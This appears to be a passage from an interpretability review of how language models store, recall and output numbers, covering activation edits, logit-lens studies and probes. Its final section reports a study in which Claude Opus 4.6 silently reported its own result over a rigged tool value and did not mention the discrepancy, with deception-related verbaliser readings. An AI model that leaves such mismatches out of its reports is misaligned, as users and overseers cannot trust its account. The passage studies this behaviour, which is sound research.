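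The edits work at the name, well before the last layers. This is consistent with the early effect that Stolfo and colleagues found at the subject of factual questions. But the edits don't show that the state at the name already contains 1902. The direction might represent how modern a person seems, and the model might then produce a year that suits a more modern Popper. In that case, the edit changes what the model uses to find the year, and the recall could happen later.

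The edits are also not very specific. Edits along the birth-year direction changed the year of death as well, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since people born later tend to die later. But edits also affected unrelated properties, with an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the intended ones. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some of the directions represent larger or smaller numbers in general.

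At the last layer, numbers seem to behave more like separate tokens than like points on a scale. When Dai and Fan gradually blended the final states of two counts, the answer jumped from one to the other about halfway. A number in between became the most likely answer in only seven of the 79 pairs that allowed one. A shift from 1902 to 1929 may therefore be possible only while the model still represents the year as a quantity. However, the two experiments used different tasks and models.

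*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) fits similar regressions for birth years and populations at every layer of two small Llama 3 models. These are probes too, so they can't show whether the model uses the information.

A direct comparison would use one model and three prompts with the same answer, such as "7 + 5 =", "The atomic number of magnesium is" and the question about Paul's 12 cups. Atomic numbers suit this better than years because most models with whole-number tokens represent each atomic number as a single token, while a year such as 1902 usually takes two or more. If the late MLPs have a large effect on the sum but not on the recalled or copied 12, that effect is specific to arithmetic rather than to writing any number. If they have a similar effect on all three, they probably help convert numbers into output.

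### When two sources give different answers

Another approach is to give the model two possible answers from different sources in the same prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested this in 31 models with questions such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" The model can copy London or recall Warsaw. They used the logit lens to compare the two answers at each layer:

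$$\Delta_\ell = \log P(\text{London}) - \log P(\text{Warsaw})$$

In every model family, the prompt's answer and the memorised answer separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This again shows that late separation is normal even when neither answer has to be calculated. The wording of the question changed how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points, so a single phrasing can't show which source a model generally uses. The study used no numerical facts, but its design would work with a prompt that states a false atomic number.

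Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491, so the model could either copy the tool's number or report the one it had calculated. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The system prompt partly explains this, because it told the model that users couldn't see the tool's output, although it also asked for accurate reports.

The attribution graph suggests that the model used both numbers when it wrote its answer but gave more weight to the one it had worked out itself while reading the question. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the model noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to mislead the user. This interpretation is uncertain because verbalisers' descriptions are often fabricated.

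This is one transcript, and the graph estimates causal effects from gradients instead of measuring them by patching. A more direct test would replace the states at the question with those from a problem whose answer is, say, 485, and leave the tool's 492 in place. If the model then output 485, it would be using the result stored at the question.

If the graph is right, the model copied a number in either case, from its own earlier work or from the tool's output. The logit lens would probably show 491 appearing in the late layers at the final position, even though the model had done the arithmetic many tokens earlier.
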